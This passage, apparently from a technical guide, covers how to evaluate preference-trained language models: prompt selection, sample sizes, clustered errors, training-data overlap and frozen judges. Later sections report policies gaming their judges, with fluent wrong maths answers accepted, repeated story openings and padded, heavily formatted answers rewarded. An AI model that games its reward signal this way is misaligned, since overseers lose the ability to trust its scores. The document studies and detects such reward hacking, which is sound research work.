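Arena-Hard v2.0 is harder but narrower. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counts 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts in its hard part. Many of these prompts have a right answer or need a working program, and a reward model doesn't run code or use an answer key. The 250 creative-writing prompts are better suited to reward-model scoring.

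MT-Bench's follow-up questions cause a different problem. By the second turn, the conversation contains the policy's own first answer, so two policies no longer respond to the same prompt. The judge's free constant for each prompt then doesn't cancel when one policy's score is subtracted from the other's. Using only the 80 opening questions avoids this, as does giving both policies the same fixed first answer.

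Logged prompts come closest to what people ask, but they need cleaning. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built the original Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, non-English text and multi-turn conversations, then grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity and complexity. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics averaging below five, then picked two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

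They tested this filtering on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, model rankings from 250 filtered prompts had a 91.5% rank correlation with those from human voters on Chatbot Arena, compared with 45.5% for 250 random WildChat prompts. Many everyday requests are evidently too easy or too vague to separate models. But the filter also discards legitimate uses. Flirty texting was a low-scoring topic, for example, so a list built this way would be a poor test of a policy meant for personal messages. Developers who know what their policy is for may do better with a larger, random sample of their own logs.

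### Does the choice of prompts change the ranking?

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO policies from Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Within each size, they varied only β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They trained every size with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 millionths) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They used more combinations for some sizes, up to 18 for the 4-billion model.

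They scored each policy on four chat evaluations and seven fixed benchmarks with answer keys or checkable instructions. The chat evaluations were Arena-Hard v2.0, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and an Elo rating from comparisons with models in the public LMArena pool. Two language models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judged the chat answers separately. Neither is a scalar reward model, so the study is only indirect evidence about scores from a frozen reward model.

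Decoding also varied between evaluations. The policies used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, the temperature was 0.7 for writing and role-play, 0.1 for science and humanities, and zero for the other four categories. For the Elo rating, they sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

The table gives rank correlations between orderings of the settings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The first two columns are averages over pairs of evaluations. The last column gives the correlation between the two judges' orderings of the nine common settings, averaged over the four chat evaluations.

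| Model size | Among chat evaluations | Among fixed benchmarks | Between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Similar settings mostly scored best across the chat evaluations, but the best settings often differed from one fixed benchmark to another. Mahadik and colleagues point out that this is partly to be expected, because the benchmarks test skills as different as school mathematics and physical common sense. The chat evaluations may agree partly because the same Qwen model judged all four, so any bias it has would shift all four rankings in the same direction.

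With a second judge, a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation, at least from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, though both judges could share the same biases. Agreement on single evaluations was also lower than the averages suggest, at 0.45 for MT-Bench with the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.57 for Elo with the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging over several prompt sets seems to have smoothed out some of the judges' differences.

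For the smallest model, the judges' rankings of the nine settings showed no detectable agreement or disagreement. Their rank correlation was −0.27, and with so few settings it would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to stand out from chance. This may be because the answers of such a small model differ too little. A very small model is therefore a risky stand-in when choosing settings for a large one.

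Relying on one prompt set can still mislead. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1-8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval correlated negatively with all three (−0.17 to −0.42). The prompts may not be the cause, because AlpacaEval also compared responses with a different baseline (GPT-4's answers) and used a judge that replied with a single token.

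### Separate prompts for tuning and testing

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best policy would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings fell below the checkpoint. Each setting had only one training run, and comparing the extremes of noisy results exaggerates the gap, so the true spread is probably somewhat smaller.

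A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs DPO with settings from an old paper could report a large lead that comes entirely from the tuning. Borrowed settings can work very badly on new data. Mahadik and colleagues reran the nine common settings on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of the original preference data. Averaged over all eleven evaluations, the setting that had been best on the original data was now the worst of the nine for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A fair comparison requires tuning every method on the same model and data, with a similar number of attempts.

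The loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide to chat scores in these experiments, although measuring it takes no new answers and no judge. The setting with the lowest loss landed, on average, 62% of the way from the best chat score to the worst. Shortened training runs were a better guide. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings over all eleven evaluations correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

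The prompts used to choose the best setting shouldn't also be used for its final score. Suppose 18 settings are equally good and none improves on the checkpoint. If each measured difference has an independent error of 0.089, as in the earlier example with 200 prompts, the best-looking setting will appear to gain 0.16 on average. With only two settings, the apparent gain would be 0.05. A method with 18 settings would therefore seem to beat a method with two by about 0.11 without being any better. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because every setting is compared with the same checkpoint on the same prompts and so the errors are partly shared, and it disappears when the chosen setting is scored on new prompts.

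Dubois and colleagues set aside 2,000 instructions for development and tuning, separate from the 805 in their evaluation. Researchers can divide their prompts the same way here. They compare settings on the tuning prompts, choose one setting per method, and score the test prompts once. If they go back to tuning after seeing the test result, they have used the test prompts for tuning too.

### Overlap with training data

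**Prompts the policy trained on.** If test prompts appear in the preference data, the DPO policy has trained on them but its SFT checkpoint has not, so the measured gain is larger than users would see on new requests. For example, 129 of AlpacaEval's prompts (16%) come from Anthropic's helpfulness test data. If a team trained on that data by mistake, and its policy gained 0.8 on those prompts and 0.3 on the rest, the overall gain would be 0.38. Two DPO policies trained on the same prompts share much of this advantage, so it partly cancels when they are compared.

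To check for overlap with the training data, researchers can search the fine-tuning and preference data for exact copies of each test prompt and for long runs of shared words, then compute the paired difference with and without the matching prompts. Few developers publish their pretraining data, so it usually can't be searched. Overlap there should have little effect on comparisons between a policy and its own checkpoint, which share their pretraining, but it can distort comparisons between model families.

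**Prompts the reward model trained on.** A reward model may have memorised which answer won on a training prompt. If so, it will favour answers that resemble the winner, and a DPO policy trained on the same pairs has learned to write such answers. The policy's gain on those prompts then partly reflects shared training data, as with the judges in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments. When none of the policies trained on the prompts, the overlap gives none of them an obvious advantage, but it makes the reward model seem more accurate than it is.

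The first check is the reward model's list of training datasets. *UltraFeedback* (2023), for example, tested its reward model on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons because neither that model nor most of its rivals had trained on them. If the list is missing or vague, one can compare the reward model's average margin between preferred and rejected answers on the suspect prompts with its margin on newly collected ones. A much wider margin on the suspect prompts suggests memorisation, although those prompts may just be easier.

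A test prompt can nearly duplicate a training prompt while sharing few words with it, as with "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" and "I need a short speech, my sister is getting married". A text search misses such pairs. An embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, can find the closest training prompt for every test prompt. Researchers still have to read the closest pairs and decide how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates, because no cut-off suits every collection.

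Near-duplicates within the test list give one request extra weight and make the standard error too small, because it is calculated as if each repeat were new evidence. They are common in logs because people resend popular prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced a public script for removing duplicates from that site's data. Duplicates can also occur across the tuning and test sets. For example, a team that tunes on Anthropic's helpfulness test data and tests on AlpacaEval uses some prompts for both.

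Public prompt sets become less trustworthy over time because their prompts spread into new training data. Using prompts written after all the models finished training avoids exact copies, though the training data may still contain similar prompts.

### How many prompts are enough

The number depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Write δ for that difference and s for the standard deviation of the paired differences, so that the standard error with n prompts is s/√n. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measurement would fall short half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84)s/√n and solving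 for n gives

n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) s / δ )²

Miller derives a more general version with extra terms for the randomness of sampled answers, which are zero under greedy decoding.

In the earlier example, the variance of the paired differences was 1.6, so s = 1.265. Detecting a difference of 0.25 then takes (2.8 × 1.265/0.25)², or about 200 prompts. Detecting 0.10 takes about 1,250. Halving the difference always quadruples the number of prompts. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest difference that a prompt set of fixed size can detect with 80% power:

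| Prompts | Example | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | MT-Bench, opening questions | 0.40 |
| 250 | Arena-Hard v2.0, creative part | 0.22 |
| 500 | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard part | 0.16 |
| 805 | AlpacaEval | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | a large held-out split | 0.08 |

These figures all use the same s, but s varies with the judge, the policies and the prompts, so researchers should estimate it from a pilot run on the tuning prompts. Two checkpoints from neighbouring training steps will produce many identical answers, which lowers s, but the true difference between them will probably be small too.

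The same formula works for a win rate. Each prompt counts as a win or a loss, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.5. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from an even split takes (2.8 × 0.5/0.05)², or 784 prompts, so AlpacaEval is just large enough. For more complicated cases, the open-source library *evalci* (2026) can estimate the power by simulation.

### Prompts that share a source or a conversation

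The formula assumes that prompts are drawn independently, but they often come in groups, such as successive turns of one conversation, questions about one document or paraphrases of one request. A policy that has improved at the subject of a conversation will tend to score higher on every turn, so four such turns provide less information than four unrelated prompts.

For grouped prompts, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. With dᵢ for the paired difference on prompt i and d̄ for the average difference, it is equivalent to

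SE = (1/n) √( Σ over groups ( Σ within the group (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction raise the standard error, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. When every group has m prompts and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the ordinary one.

Suppose the 200 prompts in the earlier example were 50 conversations of four turns each, with ρ = 0.3. The factor is √1.9, or 1.38, so the standard error rises from 0.089 to 0.123, the same as with only about 105 independent prompts. Taking one turn from each of 200 conversations would avoid this increase.

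The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H. These figures are for single models' average scores. Subtracting one policy's score from another's removes some of the difficulty shared by a group's prompts, so the ratio for paired differences may be smaller.

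Instead of using the formula, the analyst can resample by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recording how much the average difference varies between draws. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases, drawing each question together with all its rewordings.

When prompts come from only a few sources, it makes more sense to report each source separately than to use the clustered formula with source as the group. AlpacaEval has five sources, too few to estimate how much results vary from source to source, and Dubois and colleagues chose them deliberately rather than at random. The original Arena-Hard has two prompts from each of 250 randomly selected topics, so topic is a natural group for the clustered formula.

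### The mix of topics

Suppose a policy gains 0.6 over its checkpoint on letters and advice but loses 0.2 on code. On a list with 80% letters and advice, its mean gain is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. On a list with 80% code, it is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.04. Both averages are correct, and both use the same policies and judge. They differ because of the mix of prompts, so longer lists with the same proportions would not remove the difference.

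If researchers know the mix of requests that users will send, they can weight the categories to match it. The weighted gain is the sum over categories of wₖ times the mean difference in category k, where wₖ is that category's intended share. Its standard error is √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²/nₖ), where nₖ is the number of prompts in the category and sₖ is the standard deviation of their paired differences. For a service that receives equal amounts of both kinds of request, the policy above gains 0.2, whichever list the prompts came from.

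Publishing the results by category lets readers apply their own weights and see losses that the overall mean hides. It also matters because reward models are more accurate on some subjects than on others. However, scores from different categories aren't directly comparable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists Athene-V2-Chat's Arena-Hard v2.0 scores as 24.2% for creative writing and 14.3% for hard prompts. Its ranks were almost the same, 25th and 24th, so the ten-point gap does not show that it was relatively better at creative writing.

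Even within a category, the total score can stay stable while results on individual prompts change. In one test, Yorke kept two models' answers to the 500 hard prompts fixed and replaced the LLM judge GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall score moved by 0.18 points out of 100, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of the prompts. About half that many changed when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again. A frozen reward model has almost none of this rerun noise, but two reward models could still give a policy the same total with wins on different prompts.

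Small categories give imprecise results. Splitting 200 prompts into eight equal categories leaves 25 in each, enough to detect only a difference of about 0.7 when s = 1.265. Testing eight categories also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the policies were equally good in every category and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 34%. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Choosing three or four broad categories before scoring, with enough prompts in each, makes the tests more likely to detect a real difference.

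## A frozen judge facing outputs it was not trained on

A judge's accuracy depends on both the prompts and the answers it scores. Developers usually measure it on a fixed set of answer pairs, but training changes the policy's outputs, so the judge soon has to score answers unlike those in the test set. Its error rate can therefore change even though its weights are frozen.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) follows frozen judges through whole training runs in story writing. The judges are generative reward models, which are language models that read two stories and write which one is better, without giving either a score. The policies sampled their stories instead of decoding greedily. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about greedily decoded answers and scalar reward models.

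### The story-writing experiment

All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as better. They then froze this model and used it as the gold evaluator.
2. The gold evaluator labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from these labels. "Answer-only" judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to write just the verdict. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts.
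3. Each judge trained a policy by online DPO. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the software dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.
4. Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of validation prompts. The gold evaluator compared the stories from these snapshots, usually 47 per run.

On 1,000 held-out pairs of Reddit stories, the gold evaluator agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

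### How verdicts become Elo ratings

An Elo rating summarises many pairwise verdicts in one number per snapshot. With Rᵢ and Rⱼ for the ratings of snapshots i and j, the probability that i's story wins is

P(i beats j) = σ( (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / s ), where s = 400/log 10, or about 174

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rating for each snapshot in place of a reward for each answer. The researchers fixed one rating at zero and chose the others to make the recorded wins as probable as possible. A snapshot rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating it, and one rated 400 points above has a 91% chance.

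A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score whatever else is in the test, but an Elo rating depends on the opponents and on which matches took place. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained by the answer-only judge of the same size peaked at an Elo rating of 961 in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another, so only differences within one set are meaningful. Like a win rate, Elo also ignores how much better one answer is than another.

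### Accurate judges did not always train better policies

On the fixed pairs of human-written stories, thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. But Raychev and colleagues found that policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of matches. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked at 1,048 with a thinking judge and 1,013 with an answer-only one.

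When the researchers resampled the match records, five of the eight intervals for the peak gap lay entirely above zero. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge type. The two types of judge also differed in how they learned, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself made the judges worse at training policies.

A separate test varied only how long a thinking judge was trained. The judge saved after 250 steps was right on 79.2% of the fixed pairs, and the one saved after 300 steps on 82.3%, but training with the earlier judge produced the better policy. A policy's own accuracy on fixed pairs can also mislead. In *ECHO* (2026), policies that ranked held-out answer pairs more accurately tended to do worse under an external judge, with a correlation of −0.78 across runs.

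The DPO loss helps explain why average accuracy is not enough. Let βΔ be the policy's implicit reward for the better story minus its implicit reward for the worse one. A wrong label changes the loss from −log σ(βΔ) to −log σ(−βΔ), a difference of βΔ. Its effect on the weights therefore depends on how Δ changes with the weights, which varies from pair to pair.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. One judge's mistakes are unrelated to each other, so their effects partly cancel. The other's mistakes all favour stories that open with the weather, so they push the policy in one direction. Raychev and colleagues present the derivation as a possible explanation and did not measure these effects in their runs.

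*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a different result about reasoning. Policies trained with reasoning judges did well under the gold judge, but partly by writing answers that misled it.

### How a constant judge can have a changing error rate

Let e(x,y) be the judge's error on an answer, meaning its score minus the score that the answer deserves. Comparing policy B with policy A gives

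measured gain = true gain + [ average e over B's answers − average e over A's answers ]

Freezing the judge fixes the function e, but the bracket can still grow because training against this judge or a similar one favours answers with large positive error.

A simplified case in Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 99% of the SFT checkpoint's answers are good and 1% are bad. The good ones deserve 0 and the judge scores them 0. The bad ones deserve −1, but the judge scores them +1. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(1/β):

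| β | Share of bad answers | Judge's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The judge would be right 99% of the time if tested on the checkpoint's answers, but it is wrong 99.6% of the time on the last policy's answers.

More preference data of the same kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model that cannot match people's preferences everywhere will fit them best on answers like those it was trained on. They used a toy task with a known reward to measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers drawn from the current policy. The reward model was accurate at first but became less so as the policy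 changed, while the true reward rose and then fell.

In mathematics, an answer key lets researchers measure the judge's errors directly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K school problems, using rewards from frozen language models that read each solution without the reference answer. The table shows three of these judges. The error columns use sampled answers, and the last two columns use greedy answers to 200 held-out problems.

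| Judge size | Wrong answers accepted, at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | All greedy answers accepted, start to step 150 | Greedy accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose sharply while accuracy fell. The largest judge degraded least, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still tripled from its starting level. The wrong answers accepted were typically fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or one arithmetic error.

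These judges also supplied the training reward, and there was no KL penalty, so a separate scoring judge should usually do better, though it can still accept some of the same wrong answers. When Wang tested Llama-3.2-3B on wrong answers that the two larger judges had accepted, it accepted them somewhat more often than ordinary wrong answers. It accepted those from the smallest judge at close to the ordinary rate.

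A frozen judge's errors don't always grow as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 answers from a Qwen3-1.7B policy's training run against an answer key. The judge was slightly too strict, with an average reward that stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The run was short and the task had right answers, so the result may not carry over to stories.

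### A gold rating that peaked at 803 and ended at 501

In one story-writing run, the thinking judge and the policy it trained each had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. By the Elo formula, the gold evaluator would choose the earlier snapshot's stories 85% of the time, while the training judge would choose the later snapshot's 72% of the time.

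Gao and colleagues found the same divergence between proxy and gold scores, but here the gold evaluator was trained on human-written Reddit stories, and its 79% agreement with votes doesn't measure its accuracy on what the policy wrote at step 460. The stories may have become worse, or the gold evaluator may have become less reliable on them. Raychev and colleagues therefore describe the fall in gold scores as a disagreement between two judges and don't claim that people would like the later stories less.

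### The same opening line in 94% of stories

Raychev and colleagues also examined the text of some of the top-rated snapshots. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best snapshot opened with the same line. Its stories also repeated lines more often than those from the thinking run's best snapshot, which had a lower gold rating.

A judge that reads one prompt at a time can't detect this. The average score on n prompts is

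( r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂) + … + r(xₙ,yₙ) ) / n

and each term depends on one prompt and its answer. If a line makes a good opening for a single story, the judge can reward it 200 times without ever receiving the information that it is the same line. Pairwise judging has the same gap, because both stories in a comparison answer the same prompt. Adding prompts doesn't help either, since it only adds more terms of the same kind. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the general point that this sort of collapse shows up only in properties of the whole set of outputs, such as diversity, and not in any measure of single outputs.

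*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes variety within a prompt from variety across prompts when measuring diversity. Greedy answers don't show a lack of variety within a prompt, but comparing them with each other can reveal an opening repeated across prompts.

A slight preference in the judge is enough to produce such uniformity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that preference training with a KL penalty greatly over-represents the majority preference. Suppose the checkpoint uses two openings equally often, and the judge picks the first with probability 0.55 on every prompt. In the ideal solution to the training objective, the odds of the first opening are (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 1/β. The policy uses it 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the usual setting in the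 story-writing runs, the odds are about 23,000 to 1. Real training moves towards the ideal solution but stops short of it.

Uniform answers can still be good. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the later stages of training reduced diversity, while win rates on two news-summary tasks rose from 26–48% to 83–95% under a language-model judge. People who read one summary may not care that all the others have the same form, but someone who asks for several stories will.

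### How far the gold ratings can be trusted

The Reddit votes behind the gold evaluator measure preference only indirectly, because users did not compare the paired stories side by side. The researchers validated the gold evaluator and the smaller judges on the same 1,000 pairs of stories, and took the policies' validation prompts from those pairs. An oddity in those prompts could therefore affect all three validations.

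The gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may favour the answer-only judges. One possible reason, Raychev and colleagues suggest, is that fine-tuned judges might fall back on their base models' preferences when scoring unfamiliar stories, and the gold evaluator and the answer-only judges might share many of those preferences. The researchers propose comparing the gold evaluator with the original 32-billion-parameter model on human-written stories and on early and late policy outputs, but have not done so.

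The researchers also tried a different judge, Qwen3-235B, on the best snapshots from two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It compared stories on 40 prompts per setting. The answer-only run won 17 comparisons in one setting and 25 in the other, or 42 out of 80 (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). The researchers call this inconclusive.

The result raises doubts about the size of the lead. The gold ratings for these snapshots differ by 135 and 269 points, which would predict about 60 wins out of 80. Those gaps are imprecise, and their lower limits would predict only about 50 wins, just inside the interval. Either the gold ratings overstate the difference or the two judges score different qualities. The second judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it cannot substitute for human readers.

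### Checks during training

The simplest check for repeated templates is to find the most common first line among a policy's answers and count how many answers use it. A similar check works for sequences of, say, eight words: count how many different prompts have answers containing each sequence, then read the most frequent ones. The SFT checkpoint's answers to the same prompts provide a baseline, since that model may also repeat phrases. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders before counting helps to catch templates in which only a character's name changes.

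If a phrase has become common, researchers can add it to the start of the checkpoint's answers and score them again. A consistent rise in score means the judge rewards the phrase itself, regardless of the answer that follows. With a frozen reward model, this test requires one more scoring pass.

It also helps to read the answers with the highest scores and those with the largest gains over the checkpoint, because optimisation concentrates a judge's mistakes there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, recommends monitoring examples with extreme reward, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds tracking the whole distribution of scores. Estimating how common a problem is still requires a random sample of answers. Reading can also reveal errors in the reference labels. Wang's study checked 300 answers that the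 judge had accepted but the software had marked wrong, and found that the software had misread 17 of them.

Human labels need refreshing as the policy changes so that they cover its current answers. Labels on the checkpoint's answers will mostly miss mistakes that were rare at the start. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a version of their simplified case with many different bad answers, and assume that a label corrects the judge only on the exact answer it covers. If 100 bad answers together make up 1% of the checkpoint's output, their theorem implies that even 7,000 labels on its answers would very probably leave at least a dozen uncorrected, and under strong optimisation the policy needs only one to exploit.

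Their alternative, envelope sampling, starts from a policy optimised against the current judge and gives extra weight to its rarer answers. About 1,500 labels on answers chosen this way would correct all 100 with 95% probability. Both numbers are probably too high, because a real reward model would generalise from one label to similar answers. Labels would still be more useful on answers that optimisation favours.

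Finally, researchers should plot the scores over the whole of training, because a single point can give almost any result. In one comparison, Raychev and colleagues trained the same policy with their 4-billion-parameter thinking judge and with the off-the-shelf model it was built from:

| Point of comparison | Trained judge | Off-the-shelf judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each run's peak | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
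| Step 460 | 501 | 542 |

The trained judge is ahead by 261 points at the peaks and by 163 at step 450, but behind by 41 at step 460. Such a large change in ten steps suggests that the final rating is noisy. The peak rating is noisy too, and picking it adds the same bias as picking the best of many training settings. This bias would be about 110 points if 47 equally good snapshots each had an independent error of 50. Raychev and colleagues also averaged the five best snapshots, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

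Stopping all policies at the same step can also be unfair, because they peak at different times. With the same thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion one at around step 320 and the two smaller ones near the end. Over the eight matched settings, the gold rating fell from peak to final snapshot by an average of 130 points with thinking judges and 60 with answer-only ones. Comparing peaks therefore understates the difference that a user of the final models would see. A developer who plans to release the best snapshot should choose it on the tuning prompts and publish the full curve alongside the snapshot's test score.

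## Length and style in the judge's score

A policy can often raise its score just by writing longer answers. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, where they used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on open-ended requests, with a training prompt that asked for concise answers. One run used rewards from GRM-llama-3B, a general reward model trained on about 80,000 preference examples. Another used PrefBERT, the researchers' own 150-million-parameter model, which rates an answer against a reference answer. Two more used ROUGE-L and BERTScore, older measures of similarity to a reference.

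With GRM-llama-3B, the reward rose with answer length. By step 60 the policy's answers were reaching the 1,024-token limit, and the reward levelled off. GPT-4 then rated each policy's answers to about 3,300 test prompts from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers rated answers to a sample of 150 prompts on the same scale, with the models' names hidden.

| Model | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown formatting | GPT-4 rating | Human rating |
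|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 194 | 29% | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained with GRM-llama-3B | 710 | 67% | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 81% | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Trained with ROUGE-L | 182 | 22% | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Trained with BERTScore | 180 | 24% | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 146 | 16% | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, for comparison | 220 | 47% | 4.13 | 3.61 |

GPT-4 rated the GRM policy level with the PrefBERT policy and well above the starting model. The human raters put it well below the starting model and above only the supervised model.

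The human figures need some caution. The raters had designed PrefBERT, and although model names were hidden, a 710-word answer could still reveal which model wrote it. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is also lower than its rating on each of the three prompt collections (3.5 to 3.6), which is impossible for an average. The paper's text places the GRM policy second to last in the human win rates, but it came fifth of seven, ahead of the starting model. Still, the GRM policy's mean rating was below the starting model's on all three collections, so the human raters' disagreement with GPT-4 is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

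### How a reward model learns to favour length

*ODIN* (2024), an early study of length bias, used preference data from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. It reports that the chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would be right that often. The study's ordinary reward model did only slightly better, at 70.1%. It was right on 86.8% of the pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, but on 39.3% of those in which the rejected answer was longer.

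Longer answers may win because they contain more, because raters take length as a sign of effort, or both. The training loss doesn't separate these reasons. Suppose raters choose between two answers according to

P(a beats b) = σ( Δq + γΔℓ )

where Δq is the difference in quality, Δℓ is the difference in length in hundreds of tokens, and γ is the pull of length. A reward model that fits these choices learns q + γℓ as its reward, apart from the constant for each prompt. With γ = 0.3, it predicts that an answer 120 tokens longer than an equally good rival will win 59% of the time. Training can amplify such a weak preference, as in the earlier example of two story openings. In the ideal solution at β = 0.1, every 100 tokens of padding multiply an answer's odds against an equally good one by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20.

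*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback brings over the SFT checkpoint.

A reward model can learn to favour lists, headings and bold text because they are easy to detect and often accompany good answers. Researchers are still testing for such preferences. One test set in *BiasReducer* (2026) covers seven surface features, including length, assertiveness, sentiment and agreement with the user.

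Some judges score shorter answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems. A DeBERTa model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen picked it 71.0% of the time when it was verbose and 84.9% when it was concise. The same judge might score longer answers higher on other tasks, such as writing letters, so researchers should measure the direction of the bias on their own prompts.

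### Comparing policies at equal length

*ODIN* tried to remove the effect of length from both the reward model and the evaluation. Its reward model has two outputs, whose sum predicts the raters' choices. Extra loss terms train one output to track length and the other to be unrelated to it, and policy training uses only the second. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

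The researchers trained policies with many settings and plotted each policy's score against its mean answer length. A policy is on its method's frontier if no other policy from that method scores higher with answers that are as short or shorter. Comparing whole frontiers shows whether one method does better at every length. With GPT-4 as the judge, *ODIN*'s frontier was higher at mean lengths of 210 tokens or more. Eight students also preferred its policies to rivals of similar mean length.

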